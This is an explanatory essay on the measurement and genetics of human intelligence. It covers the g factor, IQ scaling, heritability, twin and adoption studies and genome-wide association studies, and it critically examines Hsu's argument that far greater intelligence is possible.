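# Variation in human intelligence and what it implies about how intelligent minds can be

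## What intelligence tests measure and what heritability means

People differ in how well they reason, learn, remember and solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have measured these differences with standardised tests for more than a century, and geneticists have looked for the DNA behind them for the past fifteen years or so. Broadly, they have found that the differences are large and partly inherited, and that the inherited part comes from thousands of places in the genome where people's DNA differs, nearly all of which have tiny effects.

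Several writers go on to infer that minds far more intelligent than any human are possible. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that people differ greatly in ability, partly because of small inherited differences, and that nobody carries all the favourable ones, so a person who carried many more of them than anyone does now would be far more able than anyone alive. Hsu, a physicist who took up genomics, thinks existing human DNA could in this way produce someone "as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal human". The physicist Eugene Wigner, who had also known Einstein and Dirac, thought the mathematician John von Neumann had the quickest mind of them all.

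It is easy to read too much into this argument by confusing three claims: that higher intelligence is possible, that the human range, from the least to the most able person, is narrow compared with what minds could be, and that this range is easy to cross. Evidence for one may not bear on the others. All three also rely on test scores and heritability, which people often misread.

### The general factor

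In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. Children who are good at mathematics, for example, tend to be better with words too, though many people expect the opposite. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews the later evidence. In the largest check, John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found that the tests correlated positively in every one, including studies by researchers who had denied that any general ability existed.

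Psychologists use these correlations to calculate g, or general cognitive ability, the common factor behind them. Suppose a thousand people take ten tests. Each person is then a point in a ten-dimensional space. If the tests were uncorrelated, the points would form a round cloud. Because the tests correlate, the cloud is longer in one direction, and a person's position along that long axis is (in the simplest method) their g score. The axis accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance in Carroll's studies. Ten tests that all correlated with one another at 0.33 would give that 40%, while ten unrelated tests would give about 10%.

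The other 60% reflects broad abilities, skills particular to each test, and luck. Tests with similar content, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would predict, so psychologists place a layer of broad abilities between g and the single tests. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme with 17 broad abilities, six of them tentative. The 17 include fluid reasoning (solving novel problems on the spot), working memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge.

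g depends only modestly on which tests one picks. Deary and colleagues report that the g factors from two different test batteries correlate highly when the same people take both. Hsu puts the agreement between reasonable definitions of g at 0.7 to 0.8, which is good, but people could still rank differently under different definitions.

### Rival explanations of g

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g, arguing that the statistical method necessarily produces it. Deary and colleagues reply that this is wrong, and the ten-test example shows why. The method always finds a longest axis, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that this axis will be long or that every correlation will be positive. Critics can raise a harder objection by accepting the correlations but disputing their cause.

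van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain what is at stake with two comparisons. Readings from a set of cheap thermometers correlate because one real quantity, temperature, drives them all. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but the index does not cause any of them. Spearman thought of g as something like temperature. A century of research has produced no agreement on what the underlying quantity would be, and candidates have included mental energy, processing speed and working memory.

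Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because any two draw on some of the same basic processes. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived the idea a century later as process overlap theory. Its central premise, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so there is no general ability for g to measure. Some processes, mainly those that control attention and working memory, are used in a great many tasks, and the theory treats them as bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* states that a person can make up for a weak verbal process with another verbal process, but cannot make up for a weak general process with a strong one.

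Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen raised several objections to shared-process accounts. They argued that some very narrow tests measure g well, though such tests should draw on few processes. They also said that some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the empirical claims behind these objections are robust, and add that Kovacs and Conway's version of the account does predict particular patterns of correlation.

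Their own proposal, mutualism, borrows its equations from ecology. Abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as a larger vocabulary helps a child reason and better reasoning helps the child learn words. Write xᵢ for the level of ability i, Kᵢ for its own limit (which depends on genes and environment), aᵢ for its growth rate and Mᵢⱼ for the help that ability j gives it:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

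Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus a fraction of each of the others. If two abilities have limits that are equally variable and unrelated across people, and each helps the other with strength 0.2, the adult abilities correlate at 0.38, so a general factor appears without a general cause.

Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from age three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should build up gradually through childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that this premise is incorrect. More fundamentally, a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations between tests, so those correlations cannot distinguish the two models. Van der Maas and colleagues suspect that shared processes, mutual reinforcement and a few especially central processes all play some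 part.

Genetic data have only partly broken the tie. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a study that found 27 places in the genome where the DNA variant associated with a higher score on one subtest was also associated with higher scores on all the others. They take this as evidence that g is not a statistical artifact, but caution that people who volunteer for large biobanks are not typical of the population. The result counts against Gould, but much less against mutualism, because in the equation above anything that raises one Kᵢ then raises every ability that xᵢ helps. Process overlap could also explain the result, since a DNA difference that affects one widely used process would produce the same pattern.

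The dispute over what g is matters mainly when we extrapolate far beyond the variation seen in humans. On any of these accounts, a person can have more of what the tests measure. If g is a single quantity, like temperature, then "much more g" describes a definite state. If g is an index of several processes, we also need to know which processes would increase and whether the others would then limit performance.

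Another criticism is that the tests leave too much out. Breit and colleagues note that most subtests in the major batteries cover only six of the broad abilities. No battery tries to measure wisdom or years of persistence on one problem. Lee and Morris therefore distinguish three terms. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge, g is the common factor that standardised tests measure, and IQ is the composite score from a particular battery. They accept that no standardised test made of separate items fully captures intelligence in this sense. Defenders of testing, including Deary and colleagues, answer that g still predicts school results, job performance and health, but agree that it is "far from being all that matters".

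Hsu gives the more pragmatic answer that a crude measure is good enough for finding relevant DNA as long as it correlates positively with real intellectual ability. That seems right for that purpose, but a correlation observed among ordinary people may not hold for someone whose ability is far outside their range.

### How a raw score becomes an IQ

A raw score, say 41 items correct out of 60, means little by itself. The test's publisher gives the test to a sample meant to represent the population and finds what share of people the same age scored lower. If 84% did, the publisher looks up the point on a bell curve that has 84% of the curve's area to its left. That point is one standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) above the average. The IQ scale sets the average at 100 and the SD at 15, so the score becomes 115.

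An IQ score is a person's rank among people of the same age, converted to a position on a bell curve. A ten-year-old and a forty-year-old can therefore both have an IQ of 100 while solving very different problems. The bell shape comes from the conversion, so it is not a discovery about minds.

The bell curve fixes how rare each score should be:

| Distance above average | IQ | Rarity | Expected in a sample of 2,000 | Expected among 8 billion people |
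|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 46 | 180 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000002 | 8 |
| +30 SD | 550 | about 1 in 10¹⁹⁷ | 0 | 0 |

A test publisher with a sample of 2,000 people can compare test-takers with real people up to a little above +3 SD. Scores beyond that depend on harder questions and on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape. The psychologist Anne Roe needed a specially difficult test for her 1952 study of 64 eminent scientists, whose median scores Hsu places around +4 SD. Hsu suggests +6 SD for von Neumann, a guess based on his reputation and colleagues' recollections.

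Ranking living people could not produce an intelligence score of +30 SD, because the top-ranked person among eight billion would stand at about +6.3 SD. Nobody has written test questions that would distinguish +30 from +20 either. Figures of this kind, including Hsu's roughly 100 SD, come from adding up the estimated effects of DNA differences and dividing the total by the SD of the present population. This calculation does not show whether a mind at that point would exist or what it could do.

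Ratios of IQ scores are not ratios of intelligence, because the scale has no zero that stands for "no intelligence" and its average of 100 is a convention. An IQ of 150 is 1.5 times an IQ of 100, but on a scale with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, the same two people would score 833 and 500, a ratio of 1.67. Comparing differences is only a little safer. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are both one SD, but they may not be equal amounts of reasoning power. The fact that the SD is only 15% of the average doesn't show that the human range is narrow, since a different choice of average would give a different percentage.

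### How reliable and how stable the scores are

Reliability is the share of variance (the square of the SD) in a test score that is not measurement error. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice within a short time. For full tests, Hsu gives correlations of 0.9 to 0.95 between the two scores, even when the tests are a year apart. At a reliability of 0.9, the error in one person's IQ has an SD of about 4.7 points. The best estimate of true standing for someone who scores +4 SD is then +3.6 SD, because measurement error has, on average, raised the highest scores.

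Over longer periods, scores change because of real changes in ability as well as measurement error. Breit and colleagues pooled 1,288 correlations from 205 studies of 87,408 people. For 20-year-olds who took a test again five years later, the average correlation was 0.76. Stability was low in preschool children, rose quickly through childhood and stayed high from late adolescence into old age. Scottish researchers retested people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11. The early scores correlated at 0.67 with scores 59 years later and at 0.54 with scores 79 years later. These correlations are high for a childhood test, but as *Intelligence as a Developing Function* points out, even a correlation of 0.7 leaves over half of the variation in the later score unexplained.

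Short tests can be less reliable, but genetic research uses them because it needs enormous samples. UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 British adults, originally gave its participants about five minutes of unsupervised testing on a touchscreen. In *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020) gave 160 people an expanded set of the Biobank tests along with standard ones, and retested 52 of them four weeks later. Scores on the reasoning test that Biobank calls "Fluid Intelligence" correlated at only 0.61 across the two sessions. The sample was small, but an earlier analysis of Biobank participants over four years found a similar correlation of 0.65.

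The same short test correlated at 0.55 with a g score from 11 standard tests. Combining all 11 Biobank tests raised the correlation to 0.83, so brief tests can measure g fairly well together even when each measures it poorly alone. A geneticist who uses only the single test has a noisy measure of g, and estimates of genetic influence will be too low unless the analysis corrects for the measurement error.

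### Variants, additive effects and heritability

A variant, or allele, is one of the alternative forms of DNA found at a given place in the genome. People inherit two copies of nearly every place, one from each parent, so they carry zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. A variant's frequency is its share of all copies of that place in a population. If the frequency is 10% and parents pair at random, 81% of people carry no copy of the variant, 18% carry one and 1% carry two.

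A trait is polygenic when many genetic variants influence it, most of them slightly. A variant's additive effect is the part of its effect that adds to the effects of other variants. If each copy of a variant adds half an IQ point whatever else a person carries, two copies add a full point. Effects are not additive when, for example, a second copy does less than the first, or one variant matters only in the presence of another. Geneticists write a person's score as the sum of the population average, the number of copies of each variant times its additive effect, the non-additive effects, and everything that is not genetic.

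A variant's contribution to the differences between people depends on its frequency as well as its effect. A variant with frequency p and additive effect a contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the variance. A variant with a half-point effect therefore contributes about 25 times as much at a frequency of 50% as at 1%, though its effect on each carrier is the same. A variant that everybody carries contributes nothing to the variance, even if no brain could develop without it.

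Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Some researchers count all genetic effects, while others count only the additive ones, which matter most for the resemblance between parents and children. For example, a hypothetical population has four equally common groups, one for each combination of favourable or unfavourable genes and good or poor surroundings. Favourable genes add 10 points and unfavourable genes subtract 10. At first, good surroundings also add 10 points and poor surroundings subtract 10.

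| | At first | Surroundings more alike | More alike, and better for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable genes, better surroundings | 120 | 115 | 135 |
| Favourable genes, worse surroundings | 100 | 105 | 125 |
| Unfavourable genes, better surroundings | 100 | 95 | 115 |
| Unfavourable genes, worse surroundings | 80 | 85 | 105 |
| Average | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Heritability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first column, genes and surroundings each contribute a variance of 100, so heritability is 0.5. This doesn't mean that half of each person's score comes from genes. Two kinds of people score 100, one held back by surroundings and the other by genes, and we can't tell them apart from the heritability. In the second column, the gap between surroundings has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so heritability has risen to 0.8 although nobody's DNA has changed. In the third, an improvement such as better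 schooling has raised everyone's score by 20 points. Heritability is still 0.8, but even people with the worst genes and the worst surroundings now score above the old average.

Height shows that a highly heritable trait can still change greatly with the environment. Hsu quotes heritabilities of 0.72 to 0.79 for adult height from twin studies in Minnesota and Finland, and shows that average height in European countries rose by almost 2 SD as nutrition and hygiene improved. A high heritability for IQ would likewise leave open what a new environment could do. It would show that existing genetic variants affect IQ under existing conditions, which must be true for the inference that far more intelligent minds are possible. But it could not show how much higher someone would score with far more of the favourable variants than anyone has ever had.

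## Twin, adoption and family studies

Relatives resemble one another in IQ, but studies of ordinary families can't separate the effects of genes and home, because parents provide both. Francis Galton found in 1869 that eminence runs in families and concluded that nature prevails "enormously" over nurture, but family trees alone could not establish this. Researchers have since studied twins and adopted children, whose circumstances partly separate the two influences.

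### The twin design

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have virtually the same DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in IQ than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

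Let A be the share of variance that comes from additive genetic effects. C is the share from the "shared environment", meaning whatever makes children of the same family alike apart from genes, and E is everything else, including measurement error. The three add up to 1. The expected correlations are then:

identical twins: r₁ = A + C

fraternal twins: r₂ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so A = 2(r₁ − r₂). Geneticists call this Falconer's formula. Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2010), in *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly*, pooled six twin studies from four countries, with about 11,000 pairs in all. In the British study, where children took web-based tests at around age 12, scores correlated at 0.67 in 1,518 identical pairs and at 0.43 in 2,500 fraternal pairs. The calculation goes:

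- heritability: A = 2 × (0.67 − 0.43) = 0.48
- shared environment: C = 0.67 − 0.48 = 0.19
- remainder: E = 1 − 0.67 = 0.33

Doubling the difference also doubles its sampling error. Even with 4,018 pairs, the 95% range around 0.48 is about 0.40 to 0.56. The remainder of 0.33 may include a good deal of measurement error, since identical twins correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 in the other five studies.

### Relatives raised apart and unrelated children raised together

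*Familial Studies of Intelligence* (Bouchard and McGue, 1981) reviewed 111 studies of family resemblance in intelligence. The average correlations were consistent with polygenic inheritance, though correlations for the same kind of relative varied markedly between studies. The table combines averages from this review with later averages for people raised apart and for adoptive siblings.

| Pair | IQ correlation | Data |
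|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | 0.86 | 34 studies, 4,672 pairs |
| Identical twins raised apart, tested as adults | 0.74 | 5 studies, fewer than 200 pairs |
| Fraternal twins raised together | 0.60 | 41 studies, 5,546 pairs |
| Siblings raised together | 0.47 | 69 studies, 26,473 pairs |
| Unrelated children raised together, tested in childhood | 0.26 | 13 studies |
| Unrelated children raised together, tested as adults | 0.04 | 5 studies |

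Fraternal twins are no more genetically similar than other siblings, yet their IQs are more alike. Because twins are the same age and experience things together, Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2009) warn in *A Twin Study of the Genetics of High Cognitive Ability* that twin studies probably overestimate the effect of shared environment on ordinary siblings.

The correlation between identical twins raised apart directly estimates heritability, with no subtraction or doubling, provided that their surroundings were unrelated. The evidence is thin, and researchers stopped relying on Cyril Burt's British study after suspicions of fraud in the 1970s. The best-known study since then is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, whose 1990 article drew on about 50 identical pairs and put heritability at about 0.70. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart"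 IQ Study*, objects that the article left out the project's results for fraternal twins raised apart, and that twins resemble each other partly because they belong to the same generation. Thomas Bouchard, who led the Minnesota study, replied in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2023) that Joseph relied on critiques of earlier studies that had already failed to replicate, and that the biases Joseph listed did not support his case.

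Similar surroundings would push the heritability estimate up. If the shared environment accounts for 20% of the variance and the separated twins' homes correlate at 0.3, the twins' IQ correlation will be 0.06 too high. Schooling may matter too. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* describes a re-analysis in which separated twins were less alike in IQ when their schooling differed more. Separated twins also shared a womb. When Bernie Devlin and colleagues allowed for this in 1997, their best-fitting models of the family correlations put heritability below 0.5. Bouchard and McGue answered that this figure was not very different from earlier estimates, and that large womb effects contradicted many previous findings.

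Unrelated children raised in the same home provide the opposite test, because only their surroundings can make them alike. They are somewhat alike in intelligence as children but hardly at all as adults. Four of the five studies of adults found correlations close to zero, and the fifth, of Americans aged about 20, found 0.19.

Homes do matter, since adoption studies have found that moving to a better-off home raises children's IQ on average. The correlation between adoptive siblings may not reflect this gain because, like heritability, it stays the same if every home raises IQ equally. Adoption studies also differ considerably in their estimates of heritability. The estimate was 0.78 in an analysis of the Texas Adoption Project, with about 300 families, and 0.33 in a more recent adoption study.

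### Why heritability rises with age

One might expect experience to accumulate and gradually swamp genetic differences. Haworth and colleagues' pooled data show the reverse:

| Average age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 17 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The age groups came from different mixtures of countries and tests, and less measurement error at 17 could account for some of the rise in heritability, but not all of it. If we count only the influences that make identical twins alike, which leaves out measurement error, the genetic share still grows from 55% at age 9 to 80% at age 17.

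The heritability of intelligence seems to start rising early. *Dramatic Increase in Heritability of Cognitive Development from Early to Middle Childhood* reports a rise from 23% to 62% among 8,791 British twin pairs, using a common factor that removes most measurement error. In *Genetics and intelligence differences*, Plomin and Deary (2014) describe a rise from about 20% in infancy to perhaps 80% in later adulthood, then a decline to about 60% after age 80. They note that studies following the same twins and adoptees over time also find an increase during childhood and adolescence.

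Heritability is the share of variation that comes from genetic differences, so it could rise merely because people's surroundings became more alike. Mollon (2018) provides some evidence against this explanation. In 6,634 people aged 8 to 21, with relatedness measured from their DNA, the genetic variance in g grew between childhood and early adulthood.

Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013), in *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, distinguish two possible mechanisms for this increase. Genes that had no influence earlier may begin to matter ("innovation"), or the same genes may come to have larger effects ("amplification"). Plomin and Deary favour amplification because largely the same genes seem to affect intelligence throughout development. In one twin study, the genetic influences on intelligence at ages 7 and 12 correlated at 0.75. They also cite a meta-analysis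 of 11,500 twin and sibling pairs in which amplification fitted the data better.

The usual explanation for amplification is that children increasingly choose their own surroundings. A child who finds reading slightly easier reads more and gets better at it. In twin studies, the whole resulting difference counts as genetic, although the extra reading caused part of it. So the effect of a genetic variant includes the effects of what people with that variant tend to do in a society that lets them do it.

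The rise in heritability with age is clearest for g. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* reports that the average heritability of narrower abilities rises from 37% in early childhood to 60% in middle childhood, then falls to 57% in adolescence and 46% in adulthood.

### The assumptions and their biases

Heritability estimates made directly from DNA are much lower than twin estimates, so it matters whether each assumption, if wrong, would raise or lower the estimates from family designs.

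The most disputed assumption is that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this makes their IQs more alike, Falconer's formula counts the effect as genetic and doubles it. If such treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the British heritability would really be 0.38. Defenders answer that similar treatment matters only if it affects IQ, and that identical twins may be treated alike because they already behave alike. The second answer is weaker than it sounds, because some of the effect would still come through the environment. A better reply is that studies of twins raised apart and of adoptive siblings do not depend on this assumption, and their averages also point to substantial heritability. Those studies have their own biases, though, so the agreement between designs makes a heritability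 near zero very hard to defend but does not settle whether the figure is 0.4 or 0.7.

Assortative mating, the tendency of similar people to have children together, biases twin estimates of heritability downwards. Plomin and Deary put the correlation between spouses at about 0.40 for intelligence, against 0.20 for height and 0.10 for personality. When parents are genetically alike, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, which narrows the gap between identical and fraternal twins. If spouses had chosen each other purely on the measured trait for many generations, correcting for a spouse correlation of 0.40 would raise the British heritability estimate from 0.48 to about 0.65 and cut the shared environment estimate from 0.19 to about 0.02. This correction is probably too large, because a DNA study found that spouses resemble each other much less genetically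 than in education. Haworth and colleagues could not measure the effect in their samples, but thought it unlikely to explain the rise in heritability with age.

The formula also assumes that genetic effects add up. Identical twins share every combination of variants, while fraternal twins share few of the complicated ones, so non-additive effects inflate the estimate. Strong non-additive effects should make identical twins more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. The British correlations, 0.67 and 0.43, fall well short of that ratio. However, shared surroundings and assortative mating both raise the fraternal correlation, which can hide non-additive effects. Plomin and Deary say that some of these effects appear once the analysis allows for assortative mating, and that the lower intelligence of children of closely related parents also points to them.

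Genes and surroundings can also interact. Suppose a variant helps children only if their home has plenty of books. Both twins live in the same home, so the twin design counts this interaction as part of heritability. If the variant instead helps children only if they have a particular teacher, and the twins have different teachers, the design counts the interaction as part of the remainder. Neither figure shows that the variant's effect depends on the child's surroundings.

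Adoption studies have a different weakness, which is that agencies screen adoptive parents, so few adopted children grow up in very poor or neglectful homes. When homes vary less, they account for less of the variation in IQ, which makes the shared environment look too small and heritability too large. Matt McGue and colleagues tested this in an American adoption sample and found that correcting for the narrower range made no real difference to the adoptive siblings' IQ correlation. Twin studies face a similar worry, because the families who volunteer may not represent the population. The Scottish surveys of 1932 and 1947 avoided this by testing nearly all 11-year-olds in the country, and data from the twins among them gave estimates of 0.70 for heritability and 0.21 for shared environment. Still, nearly all these samples come from rich Western countries, and the results may not apply in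 places where many children get little schooling.

### Is heritability lower in poor families?

If poverty keeps children from developing their abilities, genetic differences might matter less among poor children. This is called the Scarr-Rowe effect, after the psychologists Sandra Scarr and David Rowe. In 2003, Eric Turkheimer and colleagues studied seven-year-old American twins, many of them poor. In the poorest families, the shared environment accounted for about 60% of the variance in IQ and genes for almost none. In affluent families, the result was nearly the reverse.

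Later studies have often failed to find this effect. Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates pooled the evidence in 2016 and found a modest effect in the United States, but none, or a reversed one, in Western Europe and Australia. They suggested that more equal access to schools and health care might explain the difference. The American result is also uncertain. In 2017, David Figlio and colleagues found no such pattern in the school test scores of a very large sample of Florida twins and siblings. The effect might also be real in childhood and fade later, but this is hard to check because the shared environment explains so little of the variation in adult IQ that its influence has little room to differ between rich and poor.

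Asking for one answer that holds everywhere seems to us of limited use. A modest effect is plausible in some places and periods, and the near-zero heritability among poor children in the 2003 study looks like an outlier.

### Very high and very low ability

Most twins in these studies have fairly ordinary IQs, and the causes of very high ability could be different. David Lykken proposed that genius comes from rare combinations of genetic variants, an idea he called emergenesis. Others hold that exceptional performance is mainly due to training and opportunity. The continuity view is that the causes are the same, and highly able people have more of the advantages that separate an IQ of 105 from one of 95.

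Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking positively*, tested this with Swedish military records. Conscription covered about 98% of 18-year-old men, so they could draw on 3 million test results from 1968 to 2010, including some 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. They took the top 5%, who had IQs above 125 and averaged about 130, and looked at how far their brothers fell back towards 100. On the IQ scale:

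- 28,339 ordinary brothers averaged 112
- 196 fraternal co-twins averaged 114
- 185 identical co-twins averaged 121

On average, identical co-twins of top scorers had 70% of the top scorers' advantage over the mean, and fraternal co-twins had 48%. Doubling the difference, as in Falconer's formula, suggests that genes account for 44% of the gap between the top group and the average. A fuller model gave 40%. Since this method relates membership of the top group to the whole range of scores among co-twins, Shakeshaft and colleagues take the result as evidence that some of the same genes influence both high scores and scores across the whole range. They also found no sign of emergenesis, because identical twins were less than twice as alike as fraternal ones. Haworth and colleagues found a similar pattern in the earlier six-site data, with an estimated heritability of 0.50 for being in the top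 15%, compared with 0.55 across the whole range.

The Swedish results match less closely than the word "continuity" suggests. Heritability across all the twins was 0.58, and the effect of shared environment seemed larger in the top group (0.37) than in the whole sample (0.22). The methods are not strictly comparable and the top group contained few twins, so this may mean little. If assortative mating is stronger among very able people, it could also hide emergenesis, but nobody seems to have checked whether it is.

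Severe intellectual disability tends to have different causes from the rest of the range of intelligence. Plomin and Deary report that siblings of people with mild disability have an average IQ of about 85, as expected if the whole family had somewhat fewer favourable variants or worse surroundings. Siblings of people with severe disability average close to 100, because the cause is often a new mutation or an injury that the rest of the family does not share. If high ability worked the same way, the Swedish brothers would have averaged about 100 instead of 112.

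This matters for Hsu's argument because the effects he adds up come mostly from studies of ordinary people. If emergenesis were right, adding them up would give wrong predictions even for the ablest people we know of, and we would have little reason to trust the method further up. Continuity removes that objection up to roughly +2 SD. The Swedish test gave everyone in the top 5% the same score, so it could not distinguish an IQ of 130 from 160, and Shakeshaft and colleagues calculate that a country of 80 million would have only about 200 twin pairs in the top 0.025%. Hsu's figure of roughly 100 SD is fifty times as far from the average as the Swedish top group.

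It is also unclear what the favourable variants do. Plomin and Deary suggest that high intelligence requires "that everything works right", with few harmful variants. If favourable variants mostly avoid damage, the gains could run out once nothing is damaged, but could continue for longer if the variants mostly add some further capacity. Brothers and twins would resemble one another in the same way in either case, so their resemblance can't show which is right.

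## How many DNA variants affect intelligence, and how large their effects are

Twin and family studies show that genes affect intelligence, but to identify which ones, geneticists have to compare people's DNA directly. The human genome is about three billion chemical letters long, and two unrelated people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, or some three million places. In *The Fourth Law of Behavior Genetics*, Chabris, Lee and colleagues (2015) count about 8 million places where the less frequent letter makes up more than 1% of copies among people of European descent. Geneticists call these common variants, and most searches for DNA that affects intelligence have focused on them.

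### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) looks for variants that are more frequent in people with higher or lower values of a trait. To study intelligence, researchers collect DNA samples and cognitive test scores from many people. At one place in the genome, they count how many copies of a variant each person carries and fit a straight line relating test scores to the number of copies. The slope estimates how much each copy adds to the score. They repeat this at a million or more other places. They also adjust for ancestry, because a variant that happens to be frequent in a region with good schools will be associated with higher scores even if it has no effect on them.

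With a million tests, the usual 5% standard of significance would produce about 50,000 false findings. Researchers therefore accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. A variant that passes may still not affect intelligence itself. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a tested variant can pass because it is inherited along with an untested neighbour that does.

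The samples have to be enormous because the effects are tiny. In a sample of N people, a variant that accounts for a share q of the variance gives a test statistic of about √(Nq), and the statistic must exceed 5.45 to pass. For an 80% chance of passing, Nq has to be about 40. For a variant with a frequency of 50%, this means:

| Share of variance | Effect of each copy | People needed |
|---|---|---|
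| 1% | 2.1 IQ points | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 IQ points | 40,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.3 IQ points | 200,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 IQ points | 400,000 |

### From candidate genes to 205 regions

Before they had such samples, researchers picked "candidate genes" with a plausible role in the brain and often tested them in a few hundred people or fewer. In *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives* (2011), Chabris, Hebert and colleagues tried to replicate 12 of the published associations in three groups totalling almost 10,000 people. If each variant had accounted for 0.1% of the variance, between 10 and 15 of their 32 tests should have been significant at the 5% level. Only one was, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and the association for that variant ran in the opposite direction in the Swedish group. Bad data can't easily explain these failures to replicate,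 since the largest group reproduced known genetic associations with Alzheimer's disease and body mass.

The first solid findings came indirectly, from studies of education, because far more people have reported their years of schooling than have taken an intelligence test. In a study of about 126,000 people, each copy of one of the strongest variants was associated with one extra month of schooling, and the variant accounted for 0.02% of the variation. Researchers from the same consortium then tested 69 variants that were associated with education in part of these data, and found that three were also associated with g in 24,189 other people. Chabris, Lee and colleagues proposed as a general law that a typical behavioural trait is associated with very many variants, each accounting for a very small part of the variation.

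Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links*, pooled data from 14 groups, of which UK Biobank was by far the largest. They found 205 regions associated with intelligence, 190 of them new. The groups took quite different tests, and the genetic correlation between groups (the extent to which the same variants affect scores in both) averaged 0.67, so the tests did not all capture the same thing. As a check, 93% of the significant variants were associated with education in the same direction, although only 48 regions met the stricter standard for replication.

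### Filling in missing test scores

About 38% of UK Biobank participants have never taken its short reasoning test, and those who have are better educated and less deprived than the rest. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*. They first averaged each person's scores from up to five occasions, which nearly doubled the number of people with a usable score. Then they estimated (imputed) scores for everyone else from other information.

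The method treats the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. Software finds a limited number of patterns that reproduce the filled cells and uses them to fill the blanks. A score predicted partly from schooling or income can bring in the genetics of schooling and income. This happened in the first attempt, which used 154 variables. Its genetic results overlapped too much with those for height and for the "non-cognitive" part of education, which is the genetics of schooling minus what it shares with test scores. The team dropped the variables that tracked this excess signal more closely than they tracked intelligence, which left 82.

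To measure accuracy, they hid the real scores of randomly chosen participants and compared them with the imputed ones. The correlation was 0.46, down from 0.52 with the larger set of variables. That is low, but when people take the real test twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.6.

The search became more productive at each step. A lead variant in this table is the strongest marker of one independent signal:

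| Data | People | Lead variants |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the first visit | 146,467 | 92 |
| Average of all available tests | 283,418 | 390 |
| With imputed scores added | 455,402 | 550 |
| With COGENT, a separate set of studies, added | 490,700 | 620 |

Some non-cognitive signal probably remains. The imputed scores had a genetic correlation of only 0.74 with the measured ones, though this may be partly because test-takers are a select group. Adding the imputed scores also slightly raised the genetic correlations with education, household income and the non-cognitive part of education. But when van den Berg and colleagues used their results to predict real test scores in three other British groups, the predictions improved as the GWAS grew, so most of the 620 signals probably relate to cognition. A few may have more to do with staying in school or earning well, and nobody can yet tell which.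 The UK Biobank participants in these analyses all had European ancestry, so the results may not apply to other populations.

### How many variants there are

The 620 variants are only those with effects large enough to detect in a sample of 490,700 people. At that sample size, a variant at 50% frequency has an even chance of passing the threshold if each copy changes IQ by about 0.17 points, and variants with smaller effects will usually fail. These effects are on scores from a noisy test. If the test's reliability is 0.6, the effects on the underlying ability are about 30% larger, but still very small.

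Savage and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the total. One of their stronger signals, a protein-changing variant in the gene *SLC39A8*, accounts for about 0.03% of the variance, judging by its test statistic. If every variant were this strong, it would take nearly 600 to account for a fifth of the variance, roughly the share that Savage and colleagues attribute to common variants together. Nearly all are weaker, so there must be thousands. *Bivariate causal mixture model quantifies polygenic overlap between complex traits* (2019) estimates about 10,800 for educational attainment, though this depends on assumptions about how effect sizes are distributed. Hsu uses a figure of 10,000 for intelligence.

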